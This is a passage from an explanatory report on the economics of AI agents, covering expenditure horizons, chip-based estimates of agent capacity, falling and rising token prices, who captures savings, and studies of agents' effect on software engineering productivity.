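Even if an agent beats a person with the first $1,000, running it ten times for $1,000 each doesn't extend that advantage. METR compares the job to picking apples. The agent picks the low branches quickly and cheaply but can't reach any others, so those branches are already bare on the second run, while a person can still reach higher ones.

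The manager also shouldn't keep spending up to the expenditure horizon, because by then the company has saved nothing by using the agent. Suppose an agent achieves a 1% gain for its first $1,000 and needs another $2,250 for the next 0.3%. People would have charged the same $3,250 for the total gain of 1.3%, so $3,250 is the agent's expenditure horizon. If the manager stops the agent after the first $1,000, the company gets an improvement that people would have charged $2,500 for, and saves $1,500. The manager should switch to people when the agent's next 1% would cost more than theirs.

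Spending $10,000 on people alone would achieve 4%. Spending $1,000 on the agent and then $9,000 on people would achieve about 4.6%. This assumes that the people's work doesn't get harder once the agent has taken the easy gains.

### Newer models and mixed teams

The expenditure horizon measures an agent working alone, but a person working with an agent may do better than either would alone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment with newer models. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a program for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). METR randomly assigned each one Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

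If those hours cost $150 each, Fable 5 saved $540 of labour per participant and would be worth using as long as its extra tokens cost less than that. The experiment compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much either helped compared with working without AI. It suggests that a better model can be worth a lot on an open-ended problem even when a person remains in charge.

Agents are still weak at tasks that require judgment. In METR's November evaluations, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

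### Many separate jobs or one hard problem

The 3% cost ratio and the small expenditure horizons come from spending money on different kinds of work. When a company has a hundred separate bugs to fix, the hundredth repair needn't cost more than the first. On the speedrun, every extra dollar goes into the same program, after the agent has already found the improvements that are easy for it.

In the earlier example with 24% checking, an accepted result from an agent costs 54% of what it would cost from a human, so $10,000 spent on separate tasks replaces about $18,500 of human labour. By contrast, the $10,000 run with Opus 4.8 on the speedrun produced a gain that people would have delivered for about $3,750. An agent can therefore be much cheaper than an engineer for one part of the job and much more expensive for another.

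Within a single benchmark, too, a typical GPT-5 success on a one- to two-hour task cost little more than a dollar, while raising the model's time horizon took a budget many times larger. Ord's curves are most useful for deciding when to stop adding to that budget. A company with many tasks that agents already handle well can better estimate its savings from the average cost of those tasks, including failures and checking.

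## Estimating how many agents the available chips can run

A single company can start as many agents as it will pay for, but all the world's agents share a limited stock of chips. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's share of those chips could supply about 7 million worker-equivalents, where one worker-equivalent does as much work each day as a person does in eight hours.

### From chips to workers

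The calculation divides the number of tokens the chips produce in a day by the number needed to do a day of human work. Epoch AI estimated the first number in two ways. One starts with the roughly 480,000 H100 equivalents that OpenAI has for inference. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so Epoch AI assumed that they ran at 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed, or about 10²⁵ operations a day. At 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token, that comes to between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day.

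The other method starts from usage. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day. If a message took 4,000 tokens on average, and other software that uses OpenAI's models added another 25%, the total was 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined the two methods and got a median of about 19 trillion. Google's reported figures for its own models work out to about 35 trillion.

The number of tokens in a day's work is harder to estimate. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers, but only if a GPT-5 token does as much work as a token of human thought. A second estimate uses METR tasks that take a person an hour. GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million tokens on these, so a day's work would take 0.8 million to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's median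 of 7 million is near the middle of this second range on a log scale, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 400,000 to around 300 million.

The chip-based version of the calculation is

W = C / (f × n)

where W is the number of worker-equivalents, C is the operations that the chips perform in a day, f is the operations per token and n is the tokens needed for a day of human work.

| Assumption | Range | Effect on the answer |
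|---|---|---|
| Share of the chips' theoretical speed | 5% to 30% | Factor of 6 |
| Operations per token | 100 billion to 600 billion | Factor of 6 |
| Tokens for a day of human work | 240,000 to 8 million | Factor of 33 |

The last assumption matters most. Even if OpenAI published exact figures for its chips and its model, the estimate could still range from a few million to 80 million agents.

An older method compares the chips with a human brain instead of counting tokens. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, OpenAI's chips could run about 100,000 workers, a seventieth of Epoch AI's median. But nobody knows whether a model needs as much computation as a brain to do the same work. The METR figures at least come from work a model has done.

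### What a worker-equivalent can't do

The 7 million covers only tasks that GPT-5 could already do. For any other task, no number of tokens is enough, so n is infinite and W is zero. Suppose agents can do 60% of the work in an accounts department of ten people. Six worker-equivalents would do that 60%, and another thousand would add nothing because people would still have to do the rest.

Failures reduce the number further. If half of the runs fail, 7 million worker-equivalents produce the finished work of 3.5 million. People also have to check the results. In OpenAI's GDPval tests, experts took 109 minutes to assess work that takes a professional 404 minutes. At that rate, checking the output of 7 million worker-equivalents would take about 1.9 million full-time reviewers.

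Most of the 19 trillion tokens were answers to ChatGPT users, so OpenAI would have had to stop serving those users to run 7 million agents.

Seven million agents would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but Epoch AI points out that the world's working population is at least about a hundred times larger. The number would matter more if the agents all did one kind of work. The leading AI laboratories together employ about 10,000 people, so if models could do AI research, even a small fraction of these agents would far outnumber them.

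### Why agent capacity grew faster than raw computing power

Chips have improved a great deal since that estimate. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combines chip sales with a new index of chip performance to estimate that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Raw computing power, measured in 8-bit arithmetic, grew 2.6-fold over the same period.

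Raw computing power measures only how fast chips do arithmetic. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* adds memory and the speed at which chips exchange data, which often limit an agent more than arithmetic does. For every token a model writes, the chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory, along with the stored results for everything the agent has read so far. Agents on the same group of chips can share one reading of the parameters, but the chips have to fetch each agent's stored results separately.

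Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters that take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips can in theory read 576 terabytes a second, so it takes 0.87 milliseconds to read the parameters once. If B agents each have a history of about 8,500 tokens, the time needed to fetch the data for one new token each is roughly

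0.87 + 0.0005 × B milliseconds

A thousand agents therefore take about 1.4 milliseconds, hardly longer than one agent. But if each history is 15 times as long, a thousand agents take about 8 milliseconds. Reading the histories takes up nearly all of that time, so faster arithmetic would do little to shorten it.

Epoch AI's full calculation also accounts for the chips' arithmetic and the inefficiency of real systems. It covers all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

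| Input per request | Output of all these chips |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens per second |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens per second |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million tokens per second |

*Estimates for Kimi K2.6 when each request produces 1,000 tokens.*

The same chips produce 40 times fewer tokens for long requests than for short ones. The bottom row is probably too pessimistic for agents, because Epoch AI treated every request as new. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduces a benchmark of long coding sessions in which the chips can reuse more than 95% of the stored history. It also reports that such sessions now make up most inference traffic.

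Newer systems have more memory per chip and link more chips together, so each chip holds a smaller share of the model. For example, an eight-chip server with 1,000 gigabytes of memory running a 500-gigabyte model has 62.5 gigabytes per chip left for histories. A rack of 72 GB300 chips has 20,700 gigabytes and also needs only one copy of the model, which leaves about 280 gigabytes per chip. The rack has 2.3 times as much memory per chip as the server, but 4.5 times as much room per chip for histories.

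Measured differences can be much larger. On a test called AgentPerf, a GB300 chip ran 57.5 agents at once, about 41 times as many as the 1.4 on an older H200, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. NVIDIA describes the gain as up to 20 times more agents for the same electrical power. The test used DeepSeek V4 Pro, a very large model that may leave an H200 system little spare memory, so the gap would probably be smaller with a smaller model. World capacity grew much less than 41-fold because most of the older chips are still in use.

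### Bringing the estimate up to date

Multiplying 7 million by 4.6 gives 32 million worker-equivalents, which is a poor estimate for OpenAI in 2026 because the 4.6 applies to all the world's chips running a comparable workload. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, and its newer models may need more or less computation per token than GPT-5 did.

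The number of tokens per task has almost certainly changed too. If a day of human work now takes five times as many tokens, the estimate falls to 6.4 million, which is below the 2025 figure despite the new chips. If it takes a fifth as many, the estimate rises to 160 million.

Agents may come to need fewer or more tokens for each hour of human work they replace, and there is evidence for both. GPT-5.2 needed about an eighth as many tokens as o4-mini to reach a similar score on FrontierMath. But companies also give agents longer jobs now, and those use more tokens per hour of work. In the UK AI Security Institute's data, a one-hour task takes roughly a thousand times as many tokens as a one-minute task, though it is only 60 times as much work.

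Epoch AI's newer estimate avoids the problem by counting agents instead of finished work. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) starts from expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. It converts shipments from 2025 to 2027 into a number of GB300 chips, then multiplies that by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

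With the best current models, the available chips could run about 30 million to 170 million agents. An agent can run all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times as long as a full-time employee works, so these agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

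The estimate therefore depends heavily on the model. At 57.5 agents per chip, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million GB300 chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that the same hardware could run 30 million to 60 million Claude Fable 5 agents, or one or two per chip.

These figures are larger than the 2025 estimate mainly because they cover the whole industry and include chips that manufacturers haven't made yet. They also depend on every chip running agents, but developers need many chips for training, and delays in building data centres could keep others out of use. An hour of an agent's time also isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's, because the agent may finish what would take a person an afternoon or spend the hour on a run that fails.

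Even if agents did only as much per hour as people, and reviewers worked at the GDPval rate, checking all their work would take 38 million to 190 million people. Companies could use that many agents only on work that needs very little human checking.

### Why prices fall while the best results cost more

Some researchers find that AI is rapidly getting cheaper, and others that it is getting more expensive. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured both trends in the same data. They collected token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark to get the price of running the whole benchmark.

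They then fitted the equation

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

where t is time in years and the logit stretches scores near 0% and 100%, where progress is harder to see. β₂ shows how the price changes when the score stays the same. The main version excludes any model that an earlier one had already beaten on both price and score, since a careful buyer would have no reason to choose it.

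| Benchmark | All models | Open models | Open models, without hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 | – | – |

*Number of times cheaper a fixed score becomes each year.*

Anyone with suitable chips can offer an open model, so competition keeps its price close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the fall in open models' prices as technical progress. After accounting for a 30% yearly fall in hardware costs, they attribute a threefold yearly improvement to better algorithms. Prices fell faster across all models than among open ones, which suggests that developers also accepted lower profit margins, at least on the mathematics problems. The software result rests on only 13 data points, and its 90% confidence interval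 includes a slight rise in price.

Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose between threefold and 18-fold a year. The record-holders were larger models that reasoned for longer. If the best score on a test costs $10 this year, then at these rates a buyer could get the same score for $1 to $2 next year, but next year's record would cost $30 to $180.

Redwood objected to Ord that spending may rise only because tasks get longer. That objection doesn't apply here, because the questions stayed the same. On GPQA-Diamond, progress was about half as fast once the researchers held the price constant. Higher spending mattered much less for progress on mathematics and software.

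Newer estimates of how fast prices are falling differ. Stewart reports that David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimate that prices fell 47% a quarter over the past three years, or about 13-fold a year. But *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that quality-adjusted prices halved each year over 2025 and 2026, while the prices of individual models fell by about 10% a year.

The choice of models probably explains part of the difference. Zhu's data include more than 3,000 models from 86 providers, many of which few buyers would choose. Gundlach and colleagues also found that prices fell more slowly when they included poor-value models, by 3.8-fold instead of 5.3-fold on the science questions. The choice of benchmarks also matters. When Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the yearly price change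 shifted by two-thirds of the original fall.

Zhu also finds that the price per completed task has stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use has grown faster than token prices have fallen. A company gets the large savings only if it keeps a job the same and moves it to a cheaper model. If it runs every job on the newest model at high effort, it may pay as much as before or more.

### Who keeps the savings

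Suppose an agent does an $80 job with $8 of tokens and $20 of human checking. The customer is $52 better off. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI has a gross margin of about 50% on its GPT models, meaning that half of the price is left after the cost of running them. On that assumption, $4 of the $8 pays for chips, buildings and electricity, and the developer keeps the other $4, much less than the customer's $52 gain.

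The customer may not keep the saving for long. If rival companies use the same agents, they can also cut their prices, which passes the saving on to their own buyers. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO takes outside money and keeps the vote*, mentions an economist at the investment firm Apollo who found no gains in profit margins from AI outside the big technology companies. Such competition would explain that result, but it would also make sense if agents haven't yet saved companies much money.

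Developers spend a large part of their revenue on computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is close to $40 billion a year, or about 60% of the $65 billion in annualised revenue that Stewart reports. The share is higher than a 50% gross margin would suggest, partly because the spending covers training as well as customers' use.

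Linford reports from Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing that the company has also committed to $265.6 billion of fixed computing payments, equal to more than six years of spending at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic will benefit from any rates it has already fixed if the price of computing rises, but it still has to pay if customers buy fewer tokens than it expects.

The cloud companies take a similar risk on a larger scale. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned around 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the largest cloud companies would invest $770 billion in 2026. If the equipment lasts five years on average, that one year of investment costs $154 billion a year before electricity. OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualised revenue of about $105 billion. The cloud companies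 have other customers and use many of the chips for their own products, but they need demand to grow a great deal.

Amazon's capital spending passed $77 billion in one quarter, more than twice its cash flow (Linford 2026, *Nasdaq falls 2.9% as AI buildout risk shifts to suppliers*). Chip makers are safer, because they get paid for a chip whether or not anyone rents it. But Nvidia, whose chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power by Epoch AI's estimate, has discussed guaranteeing a customer's loans, which would leave it with part of the loss if that customer couldn't pay. It also faces growing competition from Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips and shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

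### How competition and scarcity change the shares

In the $80 example, the customer would pay up to $60 for the tokens before a person became cheaper. A developer whose model is the only one that can do the job could charge close to that. If a rival model can do it equally well for $5, the developer can't charge much more than $5.

Such advantages are short-lived. In early 2026, the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Kimi K2.6 cost $4 per million output tokens in May, compared with $30 for the stronger GPT-5.5. Developers can therefore charge high prices mainly for work that only the newest models can do, and the computing cost of that work has been rising.

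When chips are scarce, more of the money goes to their owners. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the supply of tokens from a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much as staff at Meta or Apple, together they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. The chips in the table above couldn't produce 4 billion per second if the requests were long.

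Epoch AI expected such a shortage to raise the price of using large models and push ordinary users towards smaller ones. Anthropic did reduce some customers' quotas at busy times. But GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have lower list prices than the models they replaced. Competition and more efficient models may have lowered prices by more than the shortage raised them. However, list prices don't show how often customers run into a limit.

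A glut of chips would move money the other way. If only a fifth of the computing power from chips shipped through 2027 served paying customers, Li and Bye calculate that it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. But if the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Cloud companies with idle chips would have to cut the rents they charge. Customers would benefit, as would developers free to negotiate new contracts, while developers with fixed payments would keep paying the old rates.

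Owners of older chips would lose the most. If a GB300 rented for an illustrative $5 an hour, each of the 57.5 DeepSeek agents it runs would cost about 9 cents an hour. An H200, which runs 1.4 agents, could match that only if it rented for about 12 cents an hour, which might not cover its electricity and upkeep. Its owner would earn more by renting it out for smaller models or short questions, which need less memory.

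## Measuring what agents add to software engineering

Long coding sessions already make up most of the traffic on AI chips, so companies have bought more agent work in software than in any other field. Researchers also have the best records of what agents produce in software.

### Why software came first

Software engineers work mostly with text files, which an agent can read and edit without taking screenshots. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, add that code has a regular structure and that model developers had a lot of it to train on.

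Checks are often cheap too. An engineer can write a test that submits an expense claim for a negative amount and confirms that the program rejects it. The computer can repeat the test after every change at almost no cost. An agent can run the same tests as it works and fix many of its own mistakes before a person reviews the result.

Engineers can also undo most mistakes. They save changes in small bundles called commits and can reverse any commit later. An agent usually works on a branch, a separate version of the code, and then submits a pull request, a request for colleagues to review the changes. If they approve, someone merges the changes into the main code, and users receive them in a later release. If an agent writes nonsense on a branch, the company wastes a run and some reviewing time. But reversing a commit can't make a leaked password secret again or restore customer records that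 a faulty release deleted. The company would need a backup to recover those records.

### Tokens, hours and lines of code

Each of these stages leaves a record, so a company can easily count the wrong thing. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, which they describe as growth in output. Tokens are the model's output, but the company pays for them, and an agent can generate many while repeating a repair that doesn't work.

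Hours of agent time have the same weakness. If a company switches to a model that works twice as fast, its agent hours fall by half even though it gets the same work done.

Lines of code are closer to a product, but more lines aren't always better. A good engineer may fix a bug by deleting 200 lines. An agent may copy 50 lines into four places instead of reusing them, and someone has to maintain all four copies.

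To measure how much the choice matters, Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, between 2022 and 2026. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone until they finish.

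| What the researchers counted | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

*Average effects, relative to developers without the tools.*

The developers produced 17 times as many lines of code as before but only 30% more releases, so their apparent productivity gain depends on which measure a manager uses. On these averages, each release took about 13 times as many lines as before.

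Releases are also an imperfect measure, because the count understates the gain if each one now contains more features. The researchers also looked at four marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the three months after release had not. Either many of the extra apps are poor or users haven't found them yet.

Developers may also start using AI just as they begin a busy project, which would exaggerate its measured effect. The researchers matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and tried the same method on ordinary coding tools as a check. Both steps make the problem less likely, though only a randomised trial could rule it out. Their data also leave out most software that companies write for internal use.

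### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

The heaviest known use of agents is inside the companies that make the models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described its researchers' use of agents in September, and OpenAI published a second report under the same main title in November. Both reports count people who build research infrastructure or manage projects as researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results of the November report.

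| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median daily use per researcher | over $600 (August) | $2,400 |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 (August) | $23,000 |
| Tasks of two to four hours completed unaided | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Tasks of four to eight hours completed unaided | 13% (March) | 35% |

*Use at list prices. Task lengths are estimates of the time a person would need.*

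By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this means agents ran for a total of 24.8 hours for every eight hours a person worked, counting agents that other agents started. The ratio measures running time, so it doesn't show that agents did three times as much research as people.

The completion rates are better evidence of results. An agent working unaided completes 46% of jobs that would take a person half a morning or a little longer. On METR's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached a 50% success rate in February on tasks that would take a person about 12 hours. The gap fits the earlier evidence that agents do much worse on a company's own messy work than on benchmarks.

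The rise from 23% to 46% may not come from better agents alone, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. An agent that completes 80% of routine tasks and 20% of unfamiliar ones will have a 50% completion rate if a researcher gives it equal numbers of each. If the researcher learns to give it nine routine tasks for every unfamiliar one, the rate rises to 74% with the same agent. The completion rate can also understate any improvement in the agents if researchers hand over harder tasks as they come to trust them. OpenAI warns that such changes affect the comparison. It also uses a model to estimate whether each task succeeded, and in the September analysis it left out tasks with unclear outcomes.

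Agents' success rates vary widely with the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Suppose that either kind of task would take an engineer three hours at $120 an hour, that an agent run costs $40, and that checking the result takes the engineer half an hour. Each attempt then costs $100. Dividing that by the success rate gives a cost per accepted result of $127 for the monitoring and $400 for the code. The engineer would cost $360 for either task, so the company would save money by using the agent for the monitoring but not for the code.

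In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An agent that needs correcting can still save a lot of time, since a researcher who spends 20 minutes correcting it on a six-hour task saves more than five hours. But the researcher has to notice the problem, and someone supervising four agents can easily miss it.

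Some benefits don't appear in these rates. Several teams at OpenAI have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance has fallen, and one team has stopped holding them. Researchers also run more experiments each than at any time since January 2025, although OpenAI now has far more computing power, which would have raised that number anyway.

### What $600,000 a year shows

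If October was typical, the median use of $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. An engineer who costs $120 an hour would cost $240,000 for the same 250 days. OpenAI's median researcher therefore uses tokens with a list price of two and a half engineers. At the 90th percentile, $23,000 a day comes to $5.75 million a year. (Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the bills as "up to $23,000 a day", but a tenth of the researchers use more than that.)

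If half of the list price is profit margin, as Epoch AI guesses, running the agents costs OpenAI about $300,000 per researcher. But when chips are scarce, OpenAI can't sell the tokens its staff use, so the real cost may be closer to the list price of $600,000.

Neither number measures what the agents produce. Median use rose by 62% from September to October. OpenAI's possible explanations include more activity, a move to more expensive models, and changes in how the models and harnesses behave. The bill could rise by the same amount whether researchers were getting more done or a new model was writing longer reasoning.

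OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the agents. The median answer was 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Taken literally, the staffing answer means that six people with agents do as much work as ten without. Each would do the work of 1.67 people, and the extra two-thirds of a person's work would be worth $160,000 a year at the engineer's rate. For the agents to be worth $600,000, a researcher would have to cost $900,000, which is possible at a leading AI laboratory but rare elsewhere. The question was hypothetical, though, so the researchers did not have to give anything up.

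A wage may also be the wrong comparison for spending on research agents. If $600,000 spent on agents helps a researcher make a $1 billion training programme 1% cheaper, the company saves $10 million. It may lose money on most of its researchers' agents and still profit overall because of a few such discoveries. A company that maintains a booking website has fewer opportunities for such large savings.

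### Trials with and without AI

Usage records can't show what the same people would have done without AI. METR ran a randomised trial in 2025 to find out. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the trial's abstract. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on established open-source projects where they had worked for five years on average. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

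Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. They had knowledge of their own code that no early-2025 model could match, so the result never applied to all programming. The tools have also changed substantially since then. The developers' mistaken beliefs are still relevant because many companies judge their agents by asking staff how much time the agents save.

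In February 2026, METR (2026) reported a follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Returning developers needed 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits needed 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out a slowdown, because both intervals include an increase in time.

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. For example, if AI halves the time for half of all tasks and makes no difference to the rest, and all tasks take equally long without it, the true saving is 25%. If developers hold back half of the tasks where AI helps, the measured saving falls to 17%, and if they hold back all of them, it falls to zero.

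METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part. Timing the work had become harder because a developer might start agents on three tasks and review a fourth in the meantime, with no clear way to divide the time among them. METR thinks it likely that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but the trial can't show by how much.

Even an accurate measure of speed could overstate the benefit. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked how much more value they created with AI, as distinct from how much longer the same tasks would have taken without it. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive chart in ten minutes instead of a day, but without AI might never have thought the chart worth making. The survey relies on workers' own estimates, and in the 2025 trial such estimates were wrong even about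 the direction of the effect.

Newer trials mostly address narrower questions. METR's pilot compared Claude Fable 5 with an older model, so every participant had AI. In an Anthropic trial by Shen and Tamkin, 52 mostly junior engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant scored 17 percentage points lower on a test of how well they understood the library. A company saves less than it expects if its engineers gradually lose the knowledge they need to review an agent's work.

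### Reviewers become the bottleneck

Records from whole companies avoid some of these problems because they cover the engineers' combined output. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data on about 700,000 workers at 718 companies from January 2021 to March 2026. The companies adopted AI tools at different times, partly because legal and security approval took longer at some. The researchers compared changes at companies that had just adopted the tools with changes at those that hadn't. This comparison is valid only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the tools.

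After companies adopted agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. These effects are much smaller than the ones on GitHub, partly because some engineers at each company didn't use the agents.

Chen and Stratton then counted finished work. Many companies track work as "issues", which they close once the code is in use, and group these into larger projects called "epics". The number of finished issues and epics rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. For agents, the data rule out a gain of more than 12%. The researchers also found no sign that individual issues had become bigger.

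Code review seems to have absorbed much of the difference. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes for revision. If a team that spends 100 hours a week on reviews receives 23% more pull requests, and each takes 20% longer to review, it will need about 148 hours, and the extra 48 must be subtracted from the time the agents saved.

Demirer and colleagues describe the same problem with a formula from economics in which one kind of work can only partly replace another. In a simplified version with a single stage of review, finished output is

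Y = [½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3)]^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code and H is the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it, with both equal to 1 before the company adopts AI. The equal weights are illustrative. The exponent of −3 comes from the researchers' estimate of how easily code can replace human effort, an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25. At zero, it couldn't replace any.

With the same reviewers, doubling the code raises finished output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and even an unlimited amount would add almost nothing more. If the company doubles both the code and the human effort, output doubles. A better code-writing agent therefore helps most if its code also needs less review, or if agents can take over some of the later stages. The formula describes the tools of the past few years, and a model that reviewers could trust would change it.

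Code review records include only the defects that reviewers find. When reviewers send more changes back, the number of bugs they miss could be rising or falling. If tired reviewers started approving everything, the records would show fewer revisions while customers received more bugs. A company also needs to count failures after release and trace them to the changes that caused them.

### Whether the code is good enough to merge

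A reviewer may reject a change even if it passes the tests. For example, an agent may fix a date-reading bug in one of a website's forms but leave the same bug in another, or write its own version of a function the project already has. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presents a benchmark that measures whether a project's maintainer would merge the agent's work. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has an interest in how people measure such agents.

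More than 20 leading open-source developers wrote the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder edition, draws on more projects and adds tasks that involve fixing security flaws and improving speed. Its reference solutions change 67% more files on average than the previous version's. The instructions are deliberately incomplete, as a colleague's would be, and the agent has to work out the rest from the existing code.

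| Model | Older version (1.1) | Points lost on the harder version | Harder version (2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 9.1 | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 10.5 | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 19.0 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 21.2 | 26.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 26.5 | 17.7% |

*Scores at each model's best reasoning effort, October 2026.*

In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. A solution that fails any of a task's blocking requirements scores zero, and other solutions receive a weighted score for how many of the remaining requirements they meet. The score is therefore not the percentage of changes that a maintainer would merge. If all tasks count equally, Fable 5.2 must have passed the blocking requirements on at least 49.1% of them, because no solution can score more than 100%. It could, for example,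 have passed them on 61% of tasks and averaged about 80% on those.

The standard may be stricter than everyday practice. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, often because closer checking found a rare case that the original missed. Some of the human engineers' changes would presumably lose marks too. A company that accepts ordinary code should expect to use more of an agent's work than these scores suggest.

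The choice of model also matters more on the harder tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3 by about 10 points on the old version and by 28 on the new one. A company that compares models only on small, well-described repairs could conclude that a cheaper model is almost as good, and its engineers could then spend much of their time correcting that model's work on larger jobs.

### What an ordinary company can afford

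OpenAI's bills are a poor guide to what other companies spend. OpenAI and Anthropic have combined revenue of about $105 billion a year. If all of it came from the employers of America's roughly 100 million knowledge workers, it would average $1,050 per worker, or about $4 per working day. This estimate leaves out other AI companies, but it also counts revenue from consumers and from customers outside America as if it came from American employers.

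AI spending per software engineer is probably much higher than that average. If 10 million engineers accounted for the whole $105 billion, employers would be paying $10,500 per engineer, or about 4% of the $240,000 that an engineer costs at $120 an hour. The 10 million is a round number for illustration, but the result suggests that AI bills are still small compared with engineering payroll at most companies, even if some spend far more.

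How much a company should be willing to spend on agents depends on how much more work its engineers finish with them. If engineers finish a fraction g more work, and each extra unit is worth what the company pays its engineers per unit, then agents pay for themselves as long as they cost less than g times the payroll. For an engineer who costs $120 an hour, or $960 per eight-hour day, that limit is $960g a day.

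| Estimate of the gain | Extra work | Break-even AI bill per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Stratton, upper limit for finished work | 12% | $115 | $28,800 |
| METR, returning developers | 22% | $211 | $52,700 |
| Demirer and colleagues, releases | 30% | $288 | $72,000 |

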